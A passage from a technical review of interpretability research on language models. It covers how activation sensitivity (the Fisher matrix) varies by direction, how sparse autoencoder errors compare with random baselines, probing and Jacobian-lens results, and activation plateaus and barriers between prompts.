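The choice of text probably lowers the numbers too. The 8B medians come from a steering experiment on verb forms such as "run" and "runs". It used only positions where the three most probable next tokens were all verb forms on a fixed list and together had at least 70% of the probability. Fewer than 1% of the scanned sequences contained such a position. When predictions are this concentrated, H has few sensitive directions, and so does G. Predictions on ordinary text are usually less concentrated. In the contexts Picozzi used to study H, the 512 most probable tokens together had only 90% of the probability on average.

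The 8B models seem to concentrate their sensitivity in few directions, but the table can't show that they do so more than GPT-2 small would if both were measured on the same kind of text with the same method.

### A spectrum that falls as one over rank

Picozzi measured the eigenvalues of H, the Fisher matrix at the output, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The 2nd to 80th eigenvalues fall roughly as one over their rank, so the 20th is about half the 10th.

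A spectrum like this has no natural cutoff, so the number of directions that count as important depends on the threshold. About 10 directions have at least a tenth of the top sensitivity, and if the pattern continued far enough, about 100 would have at least a hundredth. Each doubling of the rank adds a similar amount to the total. For example, the eigenvalues ranked 10 to 19 add up to about as much as those ranked 20 to 39, or 40 to 79. A method that keeps only the top 10 directions will therefore capture the largest individual effects but miss much of the average effect of a random error.

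The pattern comes largely from the token probabilities. A next-token distribution typically has a few likely tokens and a long tail of less likely ones. The eigenvalues' rate of decline closely matched that of Picozzi's list of token probabilities weighted by their unembedding rows (correlation 0.91).

These measurements concern H, but they help to interpret G. If the eigenvalues of a 768-dimensional matrix fell exactly as one over rank, its entropy-based effective rank would be about 152 and its participation rank about 32. The values for G at layer 11 of GPT-2 small are close to these, at 131 and about 30, so the long tail of token probabilities could account for most of the concentration near the output. At layer 3 the values are only 18 and about 6, so the layers between there and the output must add a great deal of concentration. The match at layer 11 holds only for the large eigenvalues.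 Over all 768 directions, the measured spectrum falls by a factor of more than a million, while a one-over-rank spectrum would fall by a factor of 768.

### How accurate the local prediction is

A spectrum is informative only if G predicts real effects, which it does for small errors. Picozzi compared measured with predicted KL in 99 cases, covering six model families and errors inserted a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. The predictions were off by at most about 22%, while the choice of error direction can change the effect a hundredfold.

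G's predictions are less accurate for larger errors. In another test on 11 models, Picozzi pushed activations along the plain gradient of an objective, and along a direction corrected with G that achieved the same gain. Picozzi used G to predict beforehand how many times more KL the plain gradient would cause. Over 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of the corrected direction's measured advantage to its predicted advantage was 0.967. The average ratio fell as the pushes grew, from 0.92 to 0.86 to 0.76. At the largest size, the corrected direction still caused less KL than the plain gradient, but by a smaller margin than predicted.

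Both tests measure how well G works, not how poorly length works on its own. Olmo and colleagues tested length more directly in 2024 and found that the length of an error correlated weakly with the change in loss. They used isotropic random errors in GPT-2, and within each group the lengths varied about 14-fold, from 0.13 to 1.87 times the group's mean, which is a wide enough range for an effect of length to show. The first-order estimate from the gradient generally correlated better with the change in loss, especially in later layers and for small errors. SAE errors are usually at the small end of the range they tested, so they used gradients in training SAEs.

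They also report that direction alone can change the effect of an error by up to three orders of magnitude. Much of this variation may come from how the first-order change in loss is distributed, rather than from the enormous range of eigenvalues in G. The first-order change is positive for some directions and negative for others, so it is close to zero for many. If it followed a bell curve centred on zero, the largest change among 1,000 random directions would typically be more than 2,000 times the smallest in absolute size, even if all 1,000 directions had nearly the same KL divergence. The result is therefore good evidence that length can't predict the loss on a particular next token, but weaker evidence about how uneven G is.

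### Prompt edits of nearly equal length

Length also predicts little at the very start of the model. Cavanagh and colleagues' study of single-token edits concerns input embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer. On Qwen3-0.6B, the rank correlations were 0.21 for Euclidean distance and 0.84 for the integrated Fisher distance. The study doesn't test activations in the middle of the model, where SAEs and steering usually operate.

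The design of the study explains part of this gap. The replacement tokens were close neighbours of the originals in embedding space, so the edits were all of similar length. Within a message, the standard deviation of the distances was about 15% of their mean on Qwen3-0.6B and 19% on GPT-2 small. With so little variation in length, Euclidean distance could predict little about the effects. It would surely do better on a mixture of very small and very large edits. The near-equal lengths are still useful, because they mean that direction and position account for almost all the differences in effect.

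Those differences are large. One of the messages was "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3 answer in French, and only the lowercase "vous" had a comparable effect. Replacing "shut" with "shuts" barely changed the prediction. The "Vous" edit had about 2,000 times the KL divergence of the "shuts" edit, yet Euclidean distance ranked it only 32nd among the 50 variants. The integrated Fisher distance ranked it second, behind "vous".

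Swapping function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, changed the output most, and changing word endings changed it least. On GPT-2 small, Euclidean distance ranked function-word swaps lowest, because the nearest neighbours of function words are very close in embedding space. The integrated Fisher distance ranked all three categories of edit correctly on both models. Computing it required running the model on the edited prompt, so it explains the effects more than it predicts them.

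The researchers didn't measure the spectrum, but the architecture guarantees that for a nine-token message, at least eight ninths of the input directions have no first-order effect on the next-token prediction. Such a message has 9,216 embedding entries in Qwen3-0.6B, and the prediction depends on them only through a final vector of 1,024 entries.

### A date that the model holds but doesn't use

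A direction can carry accurate information about the input and still have little effect on the output. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) show this with questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" They trained a linear probe to read the day of the year from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The probe explained 98% of the variance in the date at the layer they tested, and 99.6% at the best layer. Removing the probe's directions from the activations reduced the model's accuracy on the questions by only 0.6 percentage points.

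For comparison, they used a method called distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace to capture what the model's answers depend on. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found this way at the same layer reduced accuracy from 42% to zero, while removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by about 0.04 points on average. The damage was fairly specific to dates, with an average loss of about 3 points on 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar. The contrast between trained and random subspaces held in four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

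The average angle between the probe's subspace and the trained one was 88°, close to the 88.3° expected for two random planes in 2,304 dimensions. The probe therefore came no closer than chance to the directions that mattered. The removal experiment, not the angle, shows that the probe's own directions hardly mattered.

A probe can be misleading partly because it can succeed on an untrained network. On Pythia 1.4B before any training, the probe explained 95.6% of the variance in the date. A network with random weights still passes along information about which tokens it received, and a linear probe can recover a date from that. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network has learned to do anything with the date.

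This experiment measures G only indirectly. Removing a subspace deletes whatever part of the activation lies in it, so the length of the error differs between subspaces. The result therefore depends on both how much the activations vary in the subspace and how strongly the later layers respond. The experiment also scores only the accuracy of the answer, and removing the probe's directions could shift other predictions without changing any answer from right to wrong.

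### The Jacobian lens

Variance can mislead in the same way, since the directions in which activations vary most need not be those with the largest effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with an average over 1,000 prompts:

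J̄ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h_t is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same or a later position. Multiplying J̄ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction in activation space for each vocabulary token. The direction for "spider" is the one in which a push at this layer raises the "spider" logit most on average.

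If a push raises a logit in half of the prompts and lowers it equally in the other half, the effects cancel in the average Jacobian. They don't cancel in the average of G, because G squares them. The lens therefore finds directions with a consistent meaning across contexts, but it can miss directions with strong effects that depend on the context.

The researchers approximated each activation with a small number of lens directions, typically up to 25. These never explained more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain. For vectors representing single concepts, the share was 6–7%. To compare the behavioural effect of this part with that of the rest, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. At every token position, they swapped the item's concept for another, using either the part of each concept vector inside the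 lens directions or the part outside, and rescaled both changes to the same length. The new item reached the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part.

This clearly shows equal lengths having unequal effects, but the outcome measured favours the lens, which the researchers built to find directions that make the model say particular words. Their tests with unspoken intermediate steps are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider without saying so. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 90 such prompts, the researchers made a separate vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. The part of this vector inside the lens directions held only 10–15% of its variance, yet swapping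 that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the rest.

They also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage barely changed. After the removal, the model solved maths problems more reliably when it could write out its steps than when it couldn't, probably because the text held the intermediate results.

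The other 90% of the variance also affects the output. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the information it needed to write Spanish must have been available outside those directions. Sensitivity to a direction therefore depends partly on the task, and an average over ordinary text can hide a small set of directions that a particular kind of reasoning depends on.

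### Model sizes and outputs without measurements

We don't yet know how uneven sensitivity is in a current frontier model. Among these studies, the only complete spectra of G come from GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the studies measure only the 50 leading directions, on a narrow set of verb predictions. Picozzi's comparison of predicted with measured KL covers models up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the spectra for models up to 6.9 billion are of H rather than G. The Jacobian lens covers much larger commercial models, but an averaged Jacobian doesn't give the eigenvalues of G.

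The choice of output is just as narrow. The spectra describe only the next token, and the prompt study compares only the first token of each reply. None of these studies measures a spectrum for the distribution over whole responses, or for behaviours such as refusing a request or answering truthfully, which people who steer models often want to change.

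## Sparse autoencoder errors compared with random errors of the same size

In March 2024, an interpretability researcher published a comparison of SAE errors with isotropic random errors in GPT-2 small. For about half a year, SAE errors seemed especially harmful compared with random errors of the same size. A better baseline then removed most of the difference, and researchers began to study what SAE errors consist of.

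### The March 2024 experiment

Each SAE had about 24,600 latents, 32 for each of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The researcher ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128, and replaced the activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions. In a second run, the researcher instead replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as its reconstruction was, with every direction equally likely. Depending on the layer, the SAE errors caused 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random errors, and two to four times the rise in loss.

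If the errors are small enough for KL to grow with the square of their length, a random error would need to be 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the SAE error to have the same effect. The SAE errors still had far less effect than the worst possible error of the same length, which has at least twenty times the average effect according to Wang and colleagues' spectra.

SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but the KL divergence they caused came from their direction. Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length, without changing its direction, caused almost no KL divergence. Stretching the reconstruction back to the original length made the KL divergence slightly higher, because it also made the error slightly larger.

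Another possibility was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens resemble each other and add up through attention, while independent random errors partly cancel. To check this, the researcher replaced only the activation at token 32, in 16,000 texts, and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens. All the KL values fell, but the SAE error still had more than twice the effect of the random one at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 when the replacement was at the last layer.

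The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on attention head outputs, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 and shrinkage explained more of the difference. A smaller gap is unsurprising because an attention output is only one of the vectors that make up the residual stream.

The gap between SAE errors and random errors also varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. For several tokens at layer 6, the researcher drew 500 random errors of the same length as the SAE error and plotted their KL divergences. Some SAE errors fell near the middle of the random ones, and others lay many standard deviations above. Random directions have fairly similar effects, so an error can lie many standard deviations above the mean without having a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues' spectra imply that an error with three times the average effect lies three to eight standard deviations above the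 mean.

The whole distribution of KL values was higher for SAE errors than for random errors, so a few extreme tokens didn't cause the gap. Rare tokens didn't have larger gaps than common ones. The best predictor of a token's gap at one layer was its gap at other layers, which suggests that some contexts are hard for SAEs in general.

### Three explanations

One explanation was that the comparison was unfair. Suppose activations had 1,000 dimensions, but real ones stayed within 500 of them and the later layers barely responded to the rest. An isotropic random error would put half of its squared length where it has little effect, so an error of the same length inside the 500 dimensions would have about twice the KL. To produce a ratio of 2.2, GPT-2 small would have to use about 350 of its 768 dimensions, all equally sensitive. A ratio of 4.5 would require about 170. Because a few directions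 carry most of the trace of G, a gap of this size could arise without any special defect in SAEs.

An explanation less favourable to SAEs was that they leave out features that are active most of the time, because representing such a feature adds to the sparsity penalty at nearly every token. GPT-2 small's position embeddings, for example, span about 20 dimensions, and describing a token's position accurately could take 20 active latents at every token. Features that occur together cause a similar problem. A passage about Central Park is also about New York City, New York State and the United States, and an SAE with a limited number of active latents may omit some of these, leaving an error in a direction the model uses.

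Under the third explanation, a high KL would be a sign that the SAE's dictionary was right. Suppose the later layers use an activation only through its dot products with certain feature directions, and ignore small changes in those products. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given feature direction, so a random error of length 10 changes each dot product by only about 0.4. An SAE that had learned the right directions but activated its latents slightly too strongly or weakly would concentrate its error on a few of them, so an error of the same length could change one dot product by nearly 10.

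This account predicts that slightly changing the strengths of the active latents, without switching any on or off, will cause a larger KL divergence than a random error of the same length. The researcher who ran the March experiment thought the account too simple, because it implies that SAE errors should be unusually harmful at almost every token, and at many tokens they were not.

Under all three explanations, SAE errors lie in directions that the model uses. The explanations differ in whether this reflects a fault in the SAE, a success of the SAE, or nothing specific to SAEs. Comparing SAE errors with random errors that have the same spread as real activations helps to distinguish between them, because these random errors also favour the directions in which activations vary but involve no SAE.

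### Moving toward another activation

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel used random errors of this kind in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, though not yet to judge SAEs. They wanted to know whether the model responds more to feature directions than to other directions. They had no trusted list of features, so they moved one real activation toward another, reasoning that two texts differ in a few hundred features. For comparison, they moved the activation toward an artificial one drawn from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations.

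One experiment used GPT-2 small on ten-token texts and changed the last token's activation near the start of the model. Moving toward a real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction, whether the direction was added or the activation was rotated toward it. The angle needed to reach a KL of 0.5 nats separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though less cleanly than the individual curves suggested. The same report contained a second experiment, on the plateaus around real activations.

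The real and artificial targets had matching covariances, so the result seemed to show that the model is sensitive to features beyond the overall spread of activations. If that were right, even covariance-matched random errors would be too weak a baseline for SAE errors.

### Taking the original activation out

Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this design in the autumn of 2024. Moving from x toward a target x′ gives

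x + t(x′ − x) = (1 − t)x + t x′,

so the step adds some of the target and also removes some of the original. At layer 6, two real activations are about 82 apart on average. A step of length 20 toward a typical target therefore has t ≈ 0.25 and weakens everything in the original activation by a quarter. An SAE error or a feature direction need not do this, so the comparison is uneven.

To avoid the problem, Lee and Heimersheim took the difference between two activations, neither of them the original, scaled it to a chosen length, and added it to the original. They called these directions mixtures. In the table, x is the original activation, r and r′ are activations from unrelated texts, and g and g′ are artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

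| Random error | Direction | Uses the spread of real activations | Removes some of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Uniform | No | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | g − x | Yes | Yes |
| Real difference | r − x | Yes | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | g − g′ | Yes | No |
| Real mixture | r − r′ | Yes | No |

They compared these errors at layer 6 of GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, changing the activation at every position. Each difference had a larger effect than the corresponding mixture, so removing some of the original activation matters. Both mixtures had a clearly larger effect than isotropic errors. But the two mixtures' effects hardly differed, so most of the advantage of real over artificial activations had disappeared. They got the same results on 15 million tokens.

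It isn't obvious why the flaw produced that advantage, because both directions in the July experiment subtracted the original activation. But the advantage nearly vanished once neither direction did, which is evidence against the July result. Heimersheim added a note to the July report saying that the baseline might largely explain the difference. In the note, Heimersheim expressed doubt about the sensitive directions but not about the plateau experiment.

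The near-equality of the two mixtures is roughly what the local formula predicts. If Σ is the covariance of real activations, both mixtures have covariance 2Σ before rescaling. For errors of length ε, the average predicted KL is then about

½ ε² tr(GΣ) / tr(Σ),

whether the activations come from texts or from a normal distribution. For small errors, average KL can't reveal much about real activations beyond their covariance, so a special role for features would have to show up in larger errors or in single directions.

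### SAE errors against the new baselines

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the March experiment on the same SAEs, adding the mixtures as a comparison. SAE errors again caused much more KL than isotropic errors, but the amount was not unusual compared with the mixtures. In the forum version of their study, SAE errors caused more KL than the covariance-matched mixture at some layers and less at others, while the real mixture caused slightly more than the covariance-matched one at every layer.

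At layer 6, the match held for SAEs with different values of L0 and for SAEs from a second research group. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error vectors of ordinary SAEs to lengths of up to 101, the average KL still stayed close to that of the mixture. At equal lengths, the errors of sparser SAEs had somewhat larger effects. Unlike those of ordinary SAEs, the errors of SAEs trained on their effect on the output caused little KL at short lengths, but the KL rose steeply from a length of about 50.

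The variation between layers remains unexplained. Lee and Heimersheim suggested that it could come from the baseline, the SAEs or peculiarities of particular layers. They relied mainly on averages, and the individual curves they looked at were less clear-cut. Two kinds of error can have the same average KL even if one has a moderate effect at every token and the other a very large effect at a few. The 500-sample plots from March had shown large differences between tokens, which matching averages don't explain.

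Under the new baseline, the effect approximately disappears at layer 6, but at other layers SAE errors can still be somewhat more or less harmful than the mixtures. Later summaries sometimes overstate the correction, as when Engels, Smith and Tegmark write that the effect disappears.

### What the match explains

The correction removes the main reason to think SAE errors are unusual. It also strengthens the case against judging errors by length, because the two kinds of random error show the same problem without an SAE.

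Changing the standard of comparison does not lower the KL divergence of the SAE reconstructions. A reconstruction can do no more harm than a random error of the same size and still be a poor substitute for the activation. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result from Gao and colleagues in which inserting the reconstructions made a model perform only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computation.

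Despite the match, SAE errors may also point in different directions from the random ones. Training on squared error favours reconstructing the directions with the most variance. Suppose activations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and the SAE misses 1% of the variance on the first and half of it on the second. Its errors then have variances of 1 and 0.5, so on average a third of their squared length lies along the second axis. For random errors with the covariance of the activations, that share would be only about 1%. The two kinds of error could have the same average KL only if the model's sensitivities to the two directions happened to balance out, or if the SAE's errors were larger in contexts where they mattered less.

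High variance doesn't guarantee high sensitivity either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from work by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents to represent it. Much of the length of a covariance-matched error would also lie along such a direction, so the error would look harmless.

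A stricter test would take the SAE's error at one token, rescale it and insert it at another. These borrowed errors would have nearly the same spread as the SAE's own errors, without being tied to the context. Any remaining KL gap would show that SAEs tend to make errors in the directions that matter at that token. Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures can't show this, because they match the spread of the activations, not the errors.

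### Splitting the error into two parts

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divides each error into two parts and measures how much each part contributes to the rise in loss, whereas the random baselines compare whole errors. It uses existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all much larger models than GPT-2 small.

They first fitted a linear regression that predicts the SAE's error vector from the original activation:

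δ ≈ Bx + b,

with one matrix B and one vector b for all tokens. The prediction is the linear part of the error, and whatever remains is the nonlinear part. If an SAE always ignored some subspace, its error there would simply be minus the activation's component in that subspace, which a matrix can predict perfectly. An error that depends on which latents happened to switch on is harder to predict this way.

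Engels and colleagues fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, averaged over the entries of the vector. They explained less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. The predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. A pure shrinkage error would point along the activation, so shrinkage wasn't the main reason the errors could be predicted.

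A separate regression on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length across most models and layers. Larger SAEs also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. This fits the March finding that a token with a large KL gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers.

Engels and colleagues measured the effect on loss of adding either the linear part of the error or the remainder back to the reconstruction, using a range of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Neither part alone accounts for the rise in loss, since restoring either one reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would predict.

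At first sight, this result seems to make size a good predictor after all. But it compares two averages, each over many tokens and many directions, and differences in sensitivity can even out in such averages. A least-squares fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with its prediction, so the covariance of the whole error is the sum of the covariances of the parts:

C = C_linear + C_nonlinear.

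If G were the same at every token, the predicted KL, ½ tr(GC), would split into the same two terms. Proportional contributions would then mean that the predicted KL is, on average, about equally sensitive to both parts per unit of squared length. Two individual errors of equal length could still have different effects.

### What the two parts contain

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in other ways. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with 16,000 latents whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. The latents of the first were also somewhat easier to describe in words. This suggests that the linear part contains more features that the original SAE failed to learn.

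*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this reading with SAEs trained only on clinical text, again for Gemma 2 9B. Their errors were smaller than those of general-purpose SAEs, and a larger share of the error was nonlinear. An SAE that covers a narrow subject can use its latents for features that a general-purpose one leaves out, which reduces the linear part of the error.

Making the dictionary larger has a similar effect, but only up to a point. At the middle layers Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the SAEs grew at a fixed L0. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve puts the unexplained variance at about 31% with 16,000 latents and 22% with a million, and it levels off near 19%. If the nonlinear part keeps contributing to the loss in proportion to its size, adding latents alone won't remove the damage. A slower but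 more accurate way of choosing the active latents cut the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Calling part of the error "nonlinear" means only that a fixed matrix can't predict it from the activation. This doesn't show that the model has features that aren't directions, because the SAE is itself a nonlinear function and can produce such errors even when every feature is a direction. Shi and colleagues add that the levelling-off is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone measured, and that an average over vector entries needn't equal the share of total error variance explained. A large linear part shows that the SAE misses something systematic, but doesn't identify the missing features.

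### Later evidence from larger models

Research since 2024 also suggests that SAE errors matter. A circuit is a small set of components meant to explain how a model does a task. Some researchers build circuits from SAE latents and include the SAE errors as extra components so that the circuit doesn't leave them out. Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, their circuits largely stopped working, while removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The March experiment had found the same ordering for the residual stream and attention outputs, although the circuit test didn't hold the size of the errors equal.

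Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used a version of the improved baseline in larger models, with up to 9 billion parameters, though to test directions rather than SAE errors. They averaged the differences between 30 random pairs of activations, which produces something much like a covariance-matched mixture. They had first tried to set one threshold for all directions, based on isotropic errors, but the most sensitive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least, measured by KL. Some directions crossed the threshold almost at once and others never reached it.

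None of these later studies repeats the October comparison between SAE errors and random errors of equal length on a larger model. A repeat would need a carefully chosen baseline. In the Qwen-2.5-7B activations that Delisle and Tan studied, massive activations at a few tokens place nearly all the variance along a single axis. Two artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with that covariance would usually differ almost entirely along this axis, while two real activations from ordinary tokens would not. The two mixtures that agreed so well in GPT-2 small could then have very different effects at the same length, and whether SAE errors looked unusual would again depend on which mixture the experimenter chose.

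## Activation plateaus and thresholds

An error's length can predict its effect poorly even when its direction is fixed, because the output often barely changes as the error grows and then changes abruptly. Researchers call the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau. G describes only the immediate surroundings of an activation, so it can't be used to predict where the plateau ends.

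### The flat stretch around a real activation

Heimersheim and Mendel's July 2024 report gives the clearest early example. They rotated the last token's activation near the start of GPT-2 small toward random targets. The KL divergence barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40°. When they did the same with artificial activations that had the mean and covariance of real ones, the KL divergence rose immediately.

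Rotating an activation by 40° produces a large error, 2 sin 20° (about 0.68) times the activation's length. Activations at this layer typically have a length of about 56, so the error has a length of about 38, while two unrelated real activations are only about 50 apart.

A flat start to a KL curve proves little, though, because KL grows with the square of a small error, so every such curve starts flat. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a step-like KL curve even when they changed the activation right before the unembedding matrix, where no layers remain to suppress the error. They therefore preferred to measure L2 distance at the last layer. In 1,000 runs toward random targets, this distance first rose linearly, at a rate that differed between runs. It departed from that line at an average error length of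 about 15 and rose most steeply at about 26. So the response on a plateau is weak but not zero, and the edge may often come before 40°, although these runs moved activations in straight lines instead of rotating them.

The softmax is a weaker explanation for the difference in behaviour between real and artificial activations. When Heimersheim repeated the test at the twelfth layer instead of the second, this difference disappeared, so it must arise mostly in the layers between them.

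Neither matching the covariance of real activations nor combining realistic SAE latents is enough to produce a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues took the active SAE latents of a real activation, about 21 on average, and replaced each with another latent that is active about equally often. A second version also matched the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They moved each activation toward a random target and recorded when the L2 distance at the last layer passed 20. Real activations passed this threshold last. The angle-matched activations passed it at about the same point as draws from a normal distribution, and the simpler version passed it earlier.

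Ordinary SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so reconstruction error wasn't the main problem. Which latents occur together, and how strongly, seems to matter. However, the test uses a single threshold, so it can't distinguish a short plateau from a steeper response on the plateau. Either can make an activation reach a distance of 20 early.

### Boundaries between prompts

If real activations sit on plateaus, any two that lead to different predictions should have a boundary somewhere between them. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such boundaries in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's activation after the first layer from each of two prompts, moved from one to the other in 50 steps, and measured how far the final activation had moved. The earlier tokens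 always came from the first prompt.

The final activation hardly changed at first, jumped, and then hardly changed again during interpolation from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same text ending in "in". It changed at a nearly constant rate from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, and that similar prompts share one. But they divided each curve by its own endpoint, so a straight line shows that the change was gradual but doesn't show that it was small.

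To test this more widely, they used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and recorded the steepest slope of each curve. A straight line has slope 1, and a slope of 10 means that, at that rate, the whole change would take a tenth of the path. The typical maximum slope rose with model size. It also rose during training, and levelled off earlier in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. Untrained networks produced nearly straight lines, so networks learn plateaus during training rather than getting them from the architecture alone.

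It is less clear that the regions correspond to meanings. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of passages with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. In one of the low-slope pairs, the two passages are unrelated but end in "And when the" and "how much I am in the". After a single layer, an activation still consists largely of the current token's vector, so these regions may separate tokens more than meanings.

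Stable regions are also much larger than the polytopes that earlier researchers studied, which are regions where no neuron switches on or off. Hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (units that scale the signals inside its MLP) changed sign along a path that crossed one visible boundary, so most switches evidently make little difference to the output.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations instead of moving between prompts. They measure where a plateau ends by its plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the median response over 30 prompts passes a threshold. Since they set that threshold separately for each pair of directions, the angles can be compared within a pair but don't give a single plateau size for the model.

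### How the layers sharpen a boundary

In October 2025, researchers traced the jump through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large, again moving between prompts that differed only in the last token. Each successive layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper, and no single layer produced the plateaus. Early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

A toy calculation shows how weak effects can add up in this way. Let s be the position between two activations, from 0 to 1, and suppose that every layer maps s to 3s² − 2s³, a curve that is only slightly S-shaped. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three. A point at 0.7 moves to 0.96 after three layers. Near the middle, each layer multiplies distances by 1.5, so ten layers multiply them by about 58. G contains each layer's Jacobian twice, so sensitivity near the middle grows with the square of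 this factor.

To find out which part of each layer caused the plateaus, the researchers froze either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their average over the path. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs hardly changed the curves. The plateaus don't seem to depend on the normalisation step, since a version of GPT-2 Large without it had almost identical curves. But this version started out as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so it may have kept behaviour learned with normalisation in place.

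The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest at the boundary. Neurons switched on or off all along the path, but more did so per unit of distance at the boundary, which fits with Janiak and colleagues' count of gates.

Correction between neighbouring layers is another possible cause of plateaus in some models, but it can't be the general one. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The reversal grew when they strengthened the earlier layer's contribution, so it could in principle damp an error. But they found no such reversal in GPT-2 or Phi, which both have plateaus.

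*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that, after researchers added a steering vector at one layer, the residual stream gradually came to point the same way as in an unmodified run. The component along the injected direction also shrank roughly exponentially in absolute terms. Growth of the stream in later layers could make the error relatively smaller, but it can't explain this absolute decrease. Some of the error may have moved into other directions.

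### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, a study of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of which are covered below. The researchers extend the earlier norm-preserving rotation to move an activation x around a full circle centred on the origin. They pass the point at each angle θ through one or more layers f, which gives a closed curve η(θ), and compute the speed ‖dη/dθ‖. If the speed is 5, turning the input by 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) moves the output by about 0.05.

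The speed measures sensitivity at every point of the circle, not only at x. It equals ‖x‖ times the factor by which the Jacobian of f stretches a small step along the circle. Its square is therefore a quadratic form like G, but with the identity matrix in place of the Fisher matrix H and an output only a few layers away. The layers pull neighbouring points together where the speed is low and push them apart where it is high.

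Natural activations lie in a basin of low speed, with peaks about 90° away on either side. Artificial activations can also lie in such a basin. Over a single layer, speed didn't distinguish natural activations from artificial ones.

Finlayson and colleagues drew a circle through two activations and followed it through several layers. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, which they call a velocity barrier. They also made artificial activations, either by drawing from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of natural ones or by shuffling each coordinate among natural activations. Two artificial activations usually shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

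They tested barrier height as a classifier on 128 new pairs of natural activations. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Artificial activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, matching covariance | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
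| Shuffled coordinates | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

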